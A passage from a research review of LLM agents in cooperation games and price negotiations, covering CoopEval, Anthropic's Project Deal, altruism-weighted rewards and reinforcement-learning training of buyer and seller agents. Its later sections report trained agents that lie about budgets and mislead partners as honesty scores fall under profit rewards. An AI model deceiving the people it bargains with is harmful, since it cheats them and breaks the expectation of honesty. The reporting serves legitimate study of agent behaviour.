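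Cooperation with tit-for-tat still shrank as errors became more common, and recovery depends on the other player being willing to cooperate first. Two copies of tit-for-tat keep repeating each other's errors. With any error rate above zero, they eventually spend equal time in all four outcomes, which averages 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

Mahadew and Shock gave their agent the exact error rate, and the players could not talk. Language agents can ask whether a move was a mistake, but must then decide whether to believe the answer.

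### Regular partners and strangers

A language model that cooperates with one partner over many rounds may not cooperate with a series of new partners. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They ran every match-up and told each model to maximise its own points.

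The benchmark's four dilemmas are the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the player who named the higher one pays the other $2. Two players who name $5 get $5 each, but either could get $6 by naming $4 instead. The same reasoning then favours $3 over $4, and so on down to $2.

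In games played only once, the recent models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed in only about one case in five.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms that can make cooperation rational for a selfish player:

- Repetition lets the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
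- Reputation gives players new partners every round and shows them how those partners have behaved.
- Mediation lets players hand their move to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the players agree to a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2, defecting on a cooperator yields 1 and cooperating with a defector yields 2. Cooperation is then better whatever the other player does.

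The next table gives average scores over all four dilemmas, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well gradually replace models that score badly. It has no entry for reputation because the method does not apply there.

| Mechanism | Average with all six models equally common | Average after better scorers spread |
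|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with the records of its earlier partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Changing partners nearly halved the score, although each model could see what its new partner had done in the last three rounds. Adding the records of earlier partners made the results worse, even though those records are needed to tell justified punishment from unprovoked defection. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They defected against recent defectors 80–100% of the time.

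Tewolde and colleagues point out that a model's score in these games can be interpreted only relative to a population of partners. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen scored second-best when all six models were equally common, but second-worst after the better-scoring models had become more common.

### Mixed groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, then had the same model turn each strategy into a program. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. Each combination of model, attitude and game had 512 programs. They then mixed a model's collective and selfish programs in different proportions, in groups of 4 to 256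 players, and ran each game for 20 rounds.

The first game was a public goods game. In the second, the collective risk game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. In the third, members harvest a shared resource that can run out. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not who.

| Model | Public goods: collective share at which welfare collapses | Collective risk: collective share needed for high welfare |
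|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 40% | about 40% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 40% | about 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | no collapse | about 50% |

In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs contributed far more than the other models' selfish programs in every round but the last, so even an entirely selfish group did well. In the shared resource game, groups of four Gemini programs did well with any mixture of selfish and collective programs, but an entirely collective group of 64 achieved only about half of the possible welfare. Claude and GPT did well in collective groups of every size but badly in large groups with a selfish majority. Testing Gemini only in small groups of copies would have missed its worst result.

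Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copy the model and attitude of more successful users. The table shows the population after about 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare scaled from the worst possible total to the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
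| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Group size matters partly because it changes the payoffs. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one point gets back half a point in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective users, who then do well enough for others to copy them.

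In CoopEval, the same kind of selection raised cooperation. Players could respond to a particular partner's behaviour or bind that partner with a contract, so exploiting others no longer benefited them. In the anonymous groups, punishing a defector by defecting also hurt everyone else. The attitudes came from prompts, and the programs could not communicate or rewrite themselves, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a deployed agent would behave by default.

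In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied a similar idea to agents that divide a set of items they value differently. They treated the choice of agent as a game, called a *meta-game*. Researchers estimate what each agent earns against every other, then look for an equilibrium mix, such as one third firm agents and two thirds flexible ones in the draft-contract example.

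The competitors included nine language-model variants, agents trained with reinforcement learning, and simple rule-based agents. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and had the best balance of total gain and fairness. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models that tests among accommodating agents could have missed. GPT-4o had the worst average in CoopEval, so its good result here may not carry over to other games. Newer versions have since succeeded all of these models.

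### When the other side has a stronger model

Companies will often deploy models of different strength against each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an online marketplace for a week. Claude first interviewed each person about what to sell, what to buy and how to negotiate. Each person had a budget of $100, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

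Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People exchanged their goods according to one of the Opus-only versions, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

With other factors held constant, Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku one. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of a typical price. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller, with the same owner and the same buyer in both sales.

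The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than double the estimated penalty for a weaker buyer, so some of it probably reflects differences in the goods sold.

People with weaker agents hardly noticed. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the bundles. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle. If people had ranked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. A few dollars on a second-hand item are easy to overlook, and the participants were colleagues who had volunteered. People with more at stake may look more carefully, but few would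 have results from a parallel market for comparison.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested larger mismatches using nine older models in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Buyer and seller agents negotiated over real cars, electronics and houses. Both knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. OpenAI's o3 did best overall at getting discounts as a buyer and resisting them as a seller, while GPT-3.5 did worst. As sellers, most models earned over nine times GPT-3.5's total profit, and GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much.

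The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 points, while changing the seller against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. A weak agent therefore hurt a shop more than a customer, at least when the seller started from a known retail price and the buyer had to argue it down.

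In the more recent *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models, more capable agents increased the total gain but also took a larger share of it from weaker partners. A weaker agent can therefore end up worse off with a more capable partner. For example, if the partner raises the total from $80 to $100 but raises its own share from 50% to 70%, the weaker agent's gain drops from $40 to $30.

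### Losing through weakness and losing through kindness

An agent may get a poor price because it could not find better terms, or because it could have held out for them but chose not to. If it lacked the skill, a company can replace it with a stronger model, but if it conceded out of kindness, it may need firmer instructions or different training.

Payoffs alone may not show whether a model was exploited because it was kind or because it reasoned badly. GPT-4o was the model that partners exploited most in CoopEval's one-shot games, where it scored −0.13, below what it would have earned if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it made a strategic mistake, working out which move was better and then choosing at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better example of kindness. With contracts available, it averaged 0.56, compared with 0.80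 for the six models together, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Its score rose to 0.80 in the simulated population as the models that occasionally defected became rarer.

In Project Deal, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold it for $35. Opus had asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku had asked for $40 and came down. Two thirds of the $30 gap existed before anyone bargained, because Haiku opened too low, and only $5 came from its concession.

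If softness alone were holding an agent back, telling it to be firm should get better prices, as a push for favourable deals did for the model in O'Neill and colleagues' strategy game. In Project Deal, telling agents to be firm had no statistically significant effect on sales or on the prices that buyers paid. Items from sellers who asked for aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices those sellers had set themselves. The sample was small and could have missed a modest effect, but the choice of model clearly mattered more than the tone of the instructions.

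Comparing copies of a single model holds ability constant. In Zhu and colleagues' market, buyers with large budgets settled more readily and got smaller discounts on the same products than buyers with small budgets, although all of them had instructions to get the lowest possible price. The buyers with large budgets evidently could have done better, so their loss is closer to kindness than to lack of ability. Comparing models within a family comes closer to isolating the effect of ability, since the models share much of their training. Qwen2.5 models with more parameters got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

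The clearest difference between ability and disposition appears in the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of cases, and how much value they created depended on their capability. But which side gained at the other's expense could be predicted more reliably from a model's developer than from its capability rank. This suggests that each developer's training gives its models a distinct bargaining style, and that someone who picks the top-ranked model may still end up with a soft negotiator.

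The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a Bayesian benchmark, and the delay lost 21–34% of the best possible surplus, depending on how patient the parties were. The strongest influence on how the two sides divided the surplus was how patient the prompt told an agent to be, regardless of how much its owner actually lost by waiting. That setting accounted for 90% of the variation that Liang and Xu could explain. Changing it takes only an edit to the prompt, but the best value differed between models and between buyers and sellers.

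## Training on joint payoff or moral rules

Instead of editing a prompt, a developer can train an agent to cooperate. The simplest way is to reward the agent for its partner's gains as well as its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a moderately altruistic agent trained this way cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators.

### A fixed weight on the partner's payoff

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) models altruism by setting an agent's reward to its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's. We can apply this reward to a single round with Axelrod's payoffs.

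| Partner's move | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | Cooperating is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 0 + 5*w* | 1 + *w* | *w* is above 1/4 |
| Cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5 + 0*w* | *w* is above 2/3 |

An agent that cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point and its partner gains 4, while an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and its partner gains 3. An altruist who weighs its own loss against its partner's gain therefore has more reason to help the defector.

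If the weight *w* on the partner's payoff is below 1/4, the agent defects on everyone. If *w* is above 2/3, it cooperates with everyone, and this includes the case where the two payoffs are simply added together (*w* = 1). Between those values it cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators, so no fixed weight produces reciprocity in this game.

An agent normally has to choose before it sees its partner's move. If it expects cooperation with probability *q*, cooperating is better when *w* is above (1 + *q*)/(4 − *q*). The agent needs to be more altruistic to cooperate with a partner it trusts more. The threshold rises from 1/4 when it is sure its partner will defect to 3/7 at even odds and 2/3 when it is sure its partner will cooperate.

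The pattern comes from the payoffs, where *T* is the payoff to a lone defector, *R* to each player under mutual cooperation, *P* to each under mutual defection and *S* to a lone cooperator. The threshold is (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *P*) against a defector and (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) against a cooperator. Biologists face a similar problem when they ask how closely related two animals must be for helping behavior to spread by natural selection. With Axelrod's payoffs, Marshall's formula in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games* gives a required relatedness of 1/3 when almost nobody else cooperates and 1/2 when almost everybody does.

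The order of the two thresholds reverses when the gain from defecting on a cooperator is smaller than the loss from cooperating with a defector. With payoffs of 90, 75, 30 and 10, the threshold is 1/3 against a defector and about 0.23 against a cooperator, so an agent that puts a weight of 0.3 on its partner's payoff would reciprocate. But a developer can aim for such a narrow range of weights only if they know in advance which payoffs the agent will face. Hashidate shows that cooperation in games of this kind can also become self-fulfilling, so the same players, with the same correct beliefs about how altruistic people are, can all cooperate or all defect.

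In a price negotiation, a fixed weight also lowers the agent's reservation value. Suppose the bicycle seller's reward counts half of the buyer's gain. At $150 she loses $50 and he gains $150, so her reward is −50 + 75 = 25, which is better than no sale. She would accept any price above $100, although the bicycle is worth $200 to her. With a weight of 1, her reward is $100 at every price, including $1. An agent that had fully learned this reward would not resist a buyer who refused to raise his offer.

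### Multiplying the gains, or watching the partner

One alternative is to multiply the two gains, as the Nash bargaining solution does. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) combines a weight on the other player's payoff with proportional fairness, a similar objective that adds the logarithms of the payoffs.

In Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, the reward can be the product of the two players' gains over the 1 point each gets from mutual defection. Against a cooperator, cooperating then gives 2 × 2 = 4 and defecting gives 4 × (−1) = −4. Against a defector, cooperating gives −4 and defecting gives 0. With this baseline, the agent cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors in any prisoner's dilemma. But if the gains are measured from one point below the lowest payoff, Axelrod's payoffs become 6, 4, 2 and 1, and cooperating with a defector (1 × 6 = 6) beats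 defecting (2 × 2 = 4).

The product also protects the seller's limit, since it is negative at prices below $200. But it does not make her a firm bargainer. If a buyer will not go above $220, accepting gives a product of 20 × 80 = 1,600, while refusing gives zero. For the same reason, an agent with this reward would yield to a fixed extorter. *GTAlign* (2025) trains language models on a product of this kind, but the two parties are an assistant and its user, who are not bargaining against each other.

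Another option is to let the weight on total welfare depend on how the partner behaves. Some models seem to do this without any special training. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) infers this weight from models' written reasoning. It fell to near zero immediately after a partner stopped cooperating, and it shrank as the last round approached. Training such a model on a constant weight might remove a defence it already had.

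A rule about conduct can be even simpler. For example, a trainer can subtract points whenever the agent defects on a partner who cooperated in the previous round, which requires knowing the partner's last move but not its payoffs.

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model with both the summed reward and the conduct rule. This early work first appeared in October 2024 and used Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters. In each round the prompt gave the payoff table and both players' previous moves, with cooperation and defection labelled "action1" and "action2". A lone defector got 4 points instead of Axelrod's 5, so both altruism thresholds were 1/3 and a fixed weight could not favour defectors over cooperators.

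Tennant and colleagues call the summed reward utilitarian, because it measures the welfare of everyone involved. They call the conduct rule deontological, after the kind of ethics that judges actions by rules, and set its penalty at 3 points. The next table, calculated from their definitions, shows how much more reward the model gets per round for cooperating than for defecting.

| Reward | Partner cooperated last round | Partner defected last round | Policy it favours |
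|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | −1 | Always defect |
| Both payoffs summed | +2 | +2 | Always cooperate |
| Penalty only | +3 | 0 | Cooperate with cooperators, otherwise either move |
| Own payoff and penalty | +2 | −1 | Tit-for-tat |

Only the combined reward favours reciprocity. The penalty alone does not apply to how an agent treats a defector, so an agent that always cooperates never incurs it.

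The training partner was either tit-for-tat or a second copy of the model learning at the same time. Supplementary runs used partners that always defected, always cooperated or moved at random. Each version trained for 1,000 steps, and the researchers averaged results over five runs.

Against a tit-for-tat partner, the model trained on its own payoff learned to defect, although steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points a round instead of 1. The model trained on the summed reward reached mutual cooperation with its partner. The model trained on the penalty alone almost never defected on a cooperator, and it also learned to cooperate in general, which its reward did not require. The model trained on the combined reward avoided defecting on cooperators but otherwise split its moves about evenly between cooperation and defection.

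Tennant and colleagues then tested the models against a partner that moved at random, using new labels for the moves. The model trained on summed payoffs cooperated essentially every time, whatever its partner had just done. The model trained on the penalty alone still cooperated after its partner cooperated and mostly defected after a defection. Its reward did not encourage retaliation, so that habit must have come from something else, and a developer could not rely on it.

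The test also covered four other games with two moves each, and the conduct rule carried over well to them. Models trained on summed payoffs had more trouble, most clearly in a game where each player gets 1 if both choose the "cooperate" move and 4 if both choose the "defect" move. The model kept choosing "cooperate", which lowered the total it was trained to maximise. It had evidently learned to cooperate, or at least to pick that move, without learning that the purpose was to raise the total.

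Some of what the models learned depended on the form of the prompt. When the researchers kept the training labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model appeared moral and the moral ones appeared worse. When they described a similar situation, such as two flatmates deciding who should clean, without a payoff table, the models' choices became more random. These results are unsurprising in such a small model, but a negotiation in free text differs from the training prompt much more than any of these variations do.

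The test is also weak evidence about exploitation because its score cannot distinguish an agent that anyone can exploit from one that reciprocates. Tennant and colleagues score the models by moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available and the reward the model received. Constant cooperation never breaks the conduct rule, so the model trained on summed payoffs did as well on the rule's measure as the model trained on the rule.

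The same difference does not show up against the random partner, because that partner's moves do not depend on what the agent does. The table gives long-run points per round for the agent and then its partner, assuming each agent follows the policy its reward favours. The figures are calculated from the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| Policy | Random partner | Constant defector | Constant cooperator |
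|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1.5, 3.5 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Against the random partner, the unconditional cooperator earns only half a point less than tit-for-tat.

Later work on teaching models moral principles has moved away from games with partners. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning to align its decisions with a chosen moral framework, then checks whether the alignment holds in scenarios outside the training set. These scenarios test the principle more broadly than five matrix games do, but they include no partner who could adapt to the agent or exploit it.

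### Fine-tuning on utility functions from economics

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* draws on Tennant and colleagues' approach but teaches GPT-4o with worked examples instead of rewards. Its moral player gives equal weight to its own expected payoff and the Kantian moral question described earlier. In the examples, the player expects a partner to cooperate about as often as people did in an earlier experiment.

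The researchers tested the models on the same turn-taking prisoner's dilemma they used for training. The table shows how often each player cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs.

| Player | Moving first | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, self-interested version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
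| GPT-4o, moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The moral version reciprocates, but GPT-4o did so slightly more consistently before the training. However, when the researchers gave the untrained model the exact instructions that the human participants had received, it stopped reciprocating and cooperated even after the first player defected.

The self-interested version cooperates whenever it moves first and defects whenever it moves second, so if two copies played each other, the second mover would exploit the first every time. The researchers suggest that the model learned to cooperate first too often because that was the best move in many of its training examples.

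The Kantian rule does not always favour reciprocity either. In one set of payoffs, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator got 10. Roles are assigned at random, so if everyone defected when moving first and cooperated when moving second, each player would average 50, more than from mutual cooperation. A player who asks what would happen if everyone acted alike can therefore have reason to cooperate with a defector. With these payoffs, the moral version cooperated 32% of the time after cooperation and 38% after defection.

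An ultimatum game gives better evidence about concession. One player offers an equal or unequal split of 100 points, and if the responder refuses, each player gets only 10. The table shows how often the responder accepted.

| Responder's share in the unequal split | People | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
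| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Training made both versions much less willing to accept a small share, although neither utility function calls for that. A purely self-interested responder should take 15 points when refusing leaves it with 10, and the researchers say a Kantian one should accept any offer. The training examples came only from the prisoner's dilemma, and they seem to have changed how the model plays the ultimatum game without giving it the intended preferences there. Refusing low offers makes an agent harder to exploit, but the training was not designed to produce these refusals.

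In these games GPT-4o stated what it would do against an unspecified participant, with no actual partner. Each scenario was a separate conversation, so GPT-4o and a partner could not learn from each other's conduct. The researchers also ran a repeated pricing game between two sellers. When the prompt encouraged competition, the moral version set its prices well below the level that two self-interested sellers would reach. These lower prices benefit customers but reduce profit. The game did not test whether a hostile competitor could exploit the agent.

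### Training by negotiating with a copy

Conversation plays a larger part in *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,100 invented dilemmas, such as whether a therapist should report a client's confession when another person is in prison for the crime. Two copies of the model took opposing positions, for example protecting confidentiality and freeing the innocent person, and had up to seven turns to agree on a plan. The researchers trained one copy and kept the other frozen, except when they updated it to match the first.

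The aim was Collective Agency, which means expanding people's and systems' capacity to act through knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether the copies had agreed and scored the final plan from 0 to 5. Talks that ended without agreement scored 0.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds before agreement fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared the trained and original models' answers to 100 new dilemmas. It preferred the trained model's way of resolving the conflict in 57% or 63% of the comparisons it judged consistently, depending on how the models generated their text.

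The reward favours any agreement over none. For each dilemma, the method runs eight negotiations and compares their scores. If seven reach plans worth 4 and one fails, the average is 3.5. The failed negotiation is 3.5 below average and each agreement is 0.5 above it, so training pushes the model strongly away from whatever it did in the failed one. The score also does not measure how well the plan served the position each copy was defending. If a partner refused to budge, a model that gave in would receive the judge's score for the partner's plan, while one that held out would receive nothing.

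The frozen copy never deliberately posed that problem, because its instructions also told it to consider the other side's goal. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise and that training one model against itself may limit the variety of strategies it meets. The test dilemmas used new pairs of opposing positions, which helps check how the model handles unfamiliar topics, but the other negotiator was still a language model trying to agree. A hardball negotiator might do well against the trained model, but the experiments did not test this.

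### How little of this work involves exploitation

Of these experiments, only Tennant and colleagues' supplementary runs used an openly exploitative partner, one that always defects, and they used it only in training, not in the final test. None of the experiments paired a trained agent with an extorter, a partner making threats, or a model trained to exploit it. They show that developers can make a model more cooperative or more attentive to a rule, but not what the resulting agent would lose to a partner trying to exploit it.

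Piche and colleagues note that rational partners will exploit an agent trained to cooperate unconditionally, so such training is likely to lead to losses. Tewolde and colleagues warn that simple ways of making models more prosocial may fail under real incentives and as capabilities grow. A reward that combines the agent's own payoff with a conduct penalty looks more promising, at least in the dilemma, where it favours tit-for-tat.

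Using that reward in a price negotiation would require defining defection. One possibility is to penalise the seller for conceding less than the buyer just did, and otherwise reward her own gain. She would then match his concessions and concede no more. If he raises his offer by $5 a round from $210, she comes down by $5 a round from $340, and they meet at $275 after 13 rounds instead of at $220. The rule would stop him from wearing her down slowly, but an extreme opening offer would still lower the final price.

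## Training on the agent's own payoff

The most direct remedy for a soft agent is to reward it for the surplus it keeps and for nothing else. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this with a buyer, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. For a deal at price *P*, its reward is

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

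where *B* is the buyer's budget and *C* is the seller's cost. When the budget exceeds the cost, the reward equals the buyer's surplus share. In the bicycle sale, the man would get 0.8 for paying $220, 0.5 for paying $250 and 0 for paying $300. Failed talks also score 0. An offer above the budget ends the talks and scores −1, and so does any deal when the seller's cost is higher than the budget.

The seller in training was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software did not let it sell below cost. The two bargained over 802 products from Amazon, with up to six rounds per negotiation. At each of 60 training steps, the buyer tried eight times to buy each of 64 products, and the training reinforced the attempts that scored better than the others for the same product.

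Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 steps, its opening offers fell so low that the seller kept refusing and the number of deals collapsed. By about step 30, the buyer had raised its opening offers a little and the deals had come back. It then lowered its opening offers again but still reached a deal in about 90% of negotiations. Liu and colleagues attribute this last phase to growing skill at persuasion. The buyer could also have learned how much this one seller would concede, since it met the same seller in about 31,000 negotiations.

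In one example, a seller has a bottle of cologne that cost $23.24, and the buyer has a budget of $56. The untrained buyer offered $50, and the seller asked for $60. The buyer then offered $56, saying this was its maximum, and the seller accepted, so the buyer saved nothing. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said it could go no higher. The seller accepted $30, which left the buyer with 79% of the surplus. The buyer could have paid $26 more, and nothing in the reward discourages such false claims.

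### Sellers the buyer had not met

Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 new products with five sellers. One was the seller from training, and another was GPT-5.4, which the buyer had never faced. The other three ran on the same model as the training seller, but one was also told to beg, one to insult and threaten the buyer, and one to refuse almost every offer. The last column shows the trained buyer's reward divided by its deal rate, which approximates its share of the surplus in the deals it closed.

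| Seller | Untrained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4 buyer's reward | Trained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4 buyer's deals | Trained buyer's deals | Trained buyer's share of closed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.013 | 0.402 | 0.766 | 92% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.274 | 0.182 | 0.408 | 91% | 75% | 54% |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.380 | 0.695 | 89% | 77% | 91% |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.227 | 0.499 | 64% | 73% | 68% |
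| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.026 | 0.117 | 7% | 40% | 29% |

(The GPT-5.4 buyer used its high reasoning setting. Elsewhere in the paper its rewards against the insulting and unyielding sellers are lower, at 0.126 and −0.001.)

Against the seller used in training, the trained buyer earned nearly twice GPT-5.4's reward and closed just as many deals. Its firmness lost deals only against a seller from outside the training. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, it closed 75% of its talks, compared with 91% for a GPT-5.4 buyer. The trained buyer still did much better for its owner, but at the seller's expense. Subtracting the buyer's reward from the deal rate leaves the seller with about 0.34 of the possible gain, compared with 0.73 against a GPT-5.4 buyer. The two sides' combined gain falls by about 16 points.

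Pleading did not work on either buyer. GPT-5.4 paid the begging seller hardly more than the plain one, which is some evidence that recent models resist pleas better than the older models in *NegotiationArena*. The trained buyer took a larger share of each deal from the begging seller than from the plain one.

The trained buyer's average reward against the unyielding seller is the highest in its row, but only 12% of the available surplus. The buyer closed two deals in five and kept less than a third of the surplus on those deals. Its reward gives it no reason to refuse a poor deal, since a buyer with a budget of $300 scores 0.1 by paying $290 for the bicycle and 0 by walking away. Press and Dyson's simulated partner gave in to its extorter for the same reason.

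In the last column of the table, the buyer kept 91% of the surplus when the seller pleaded, 83% when the seller had no special instructions, and 29% when the seller refused to move. The buyer is hardest on the partners who give way most easily, whereas a reciprocator would treat them best.

### Profit and honesty

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured honesty. In their game, a buyer and a seller each submit a price and a short message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price, they trade at the midpoint. The two sides' price limits always overlap, so a deal is always possible, and the researchers vary which side knows the other's limit. GPT-5.2, which sees both limits, rates honesty from 0 to 4. An agent scores 0 if it lies outright about its limit, 1 if it misleads without technically lying, and 2 if it only withholds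 what would hurt it.

Five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit and the other side did not know theirs. Misleading the partner did not help. When a seller run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the buyer's limit, it kept 29% of the surplus, and the buyer, who did not know the seller's limit, got 70%, although theory predicts that the better-informed side gets more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the better-informed agent conceded towards the other agent's extreme offers.

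They then trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, against the untrained model to maximise its own share of the surplus, with failed talks counting as zero. They used two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ mainly in how they limit the size of each update. In the table, the first two columns of figures are fractions of the surplus, and the last uses the 0–4 scale. All the figures are for the condition each agent trained in, where it knew its opponent's limit but the opponent did not know the agent's.

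| Trained agent | Price moved in its favour by | Its own average gain rose by | Its honesty fell by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The least honest agent, the CISPO seller, also got the smallest benefit. It raised its price further than the GRPO seller did, but its deal rate fell by 28 points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller. Its average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. The untrained buyer was partly at fault, because under the halfway rule the price can exceed the buyer's limit only if the buyer bids above that limit. This game allowed such bids, whereas Liu and colleagues end the talks when a buyer makes one.

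The trained sellers did worse still when neither side knew the other's limit, as is normal in real bargaining. They had learned to hold firm while they could see the buyer's limit, and they stayed firm without that information. Their prices in closed deals were higher than the untrained seller's by nearly half the surplus, but they lost so many deals that their average payoff fell by 0.10 (GRPO) and 0.28 (CISPO).

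Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model in both roles against itself. Agents that train together in social dilemmas tend to become greedy, and the two copies here did not settle on an even split. When two copies of the CISPO-trained model played and the seller did not know the buyer's limit, the price in closed deals rose by 0.21 of the surplus. The seller's average payoff rose by 0.15 and the buyer's fell by 0.22, so their combined payoff dropped from 0.90 to 0.83 of the available surplus. The combined payoff fell most, by 0.14, when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit.

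The sellers' messages gave no sign of this. In one negotiation over a bag of salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17. The trained seller wrote a friendly message saying it wanted a price that benefited both parties, and asked for $7.00. They closed at $6.50, so the buyer lost 33 cents.

These agents met only the untrained model or copies of themselves, so the experiments do not show what they would do with an unfamiliar partner. They also remembered nothing between sales, so no buyer could punish a lie later. The drop in honesty seems to come from the profit reward. Training had replaced raw payoffs with rankings, but the GRPO buyer's honesty still fell by 0.30 without that step.

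### Holding out or closing the deal

A firm agent can win a larger share of the surplus without losing deals. Bergemann and colleagues had five frontier models play 15,000 negotiations against each other, and the model with the highest surplus share also had the highest deal rate. It opened far from its limit and then conceded enough to close. The buyer that conceded most readily had the lowest share and the lowest deal rate.

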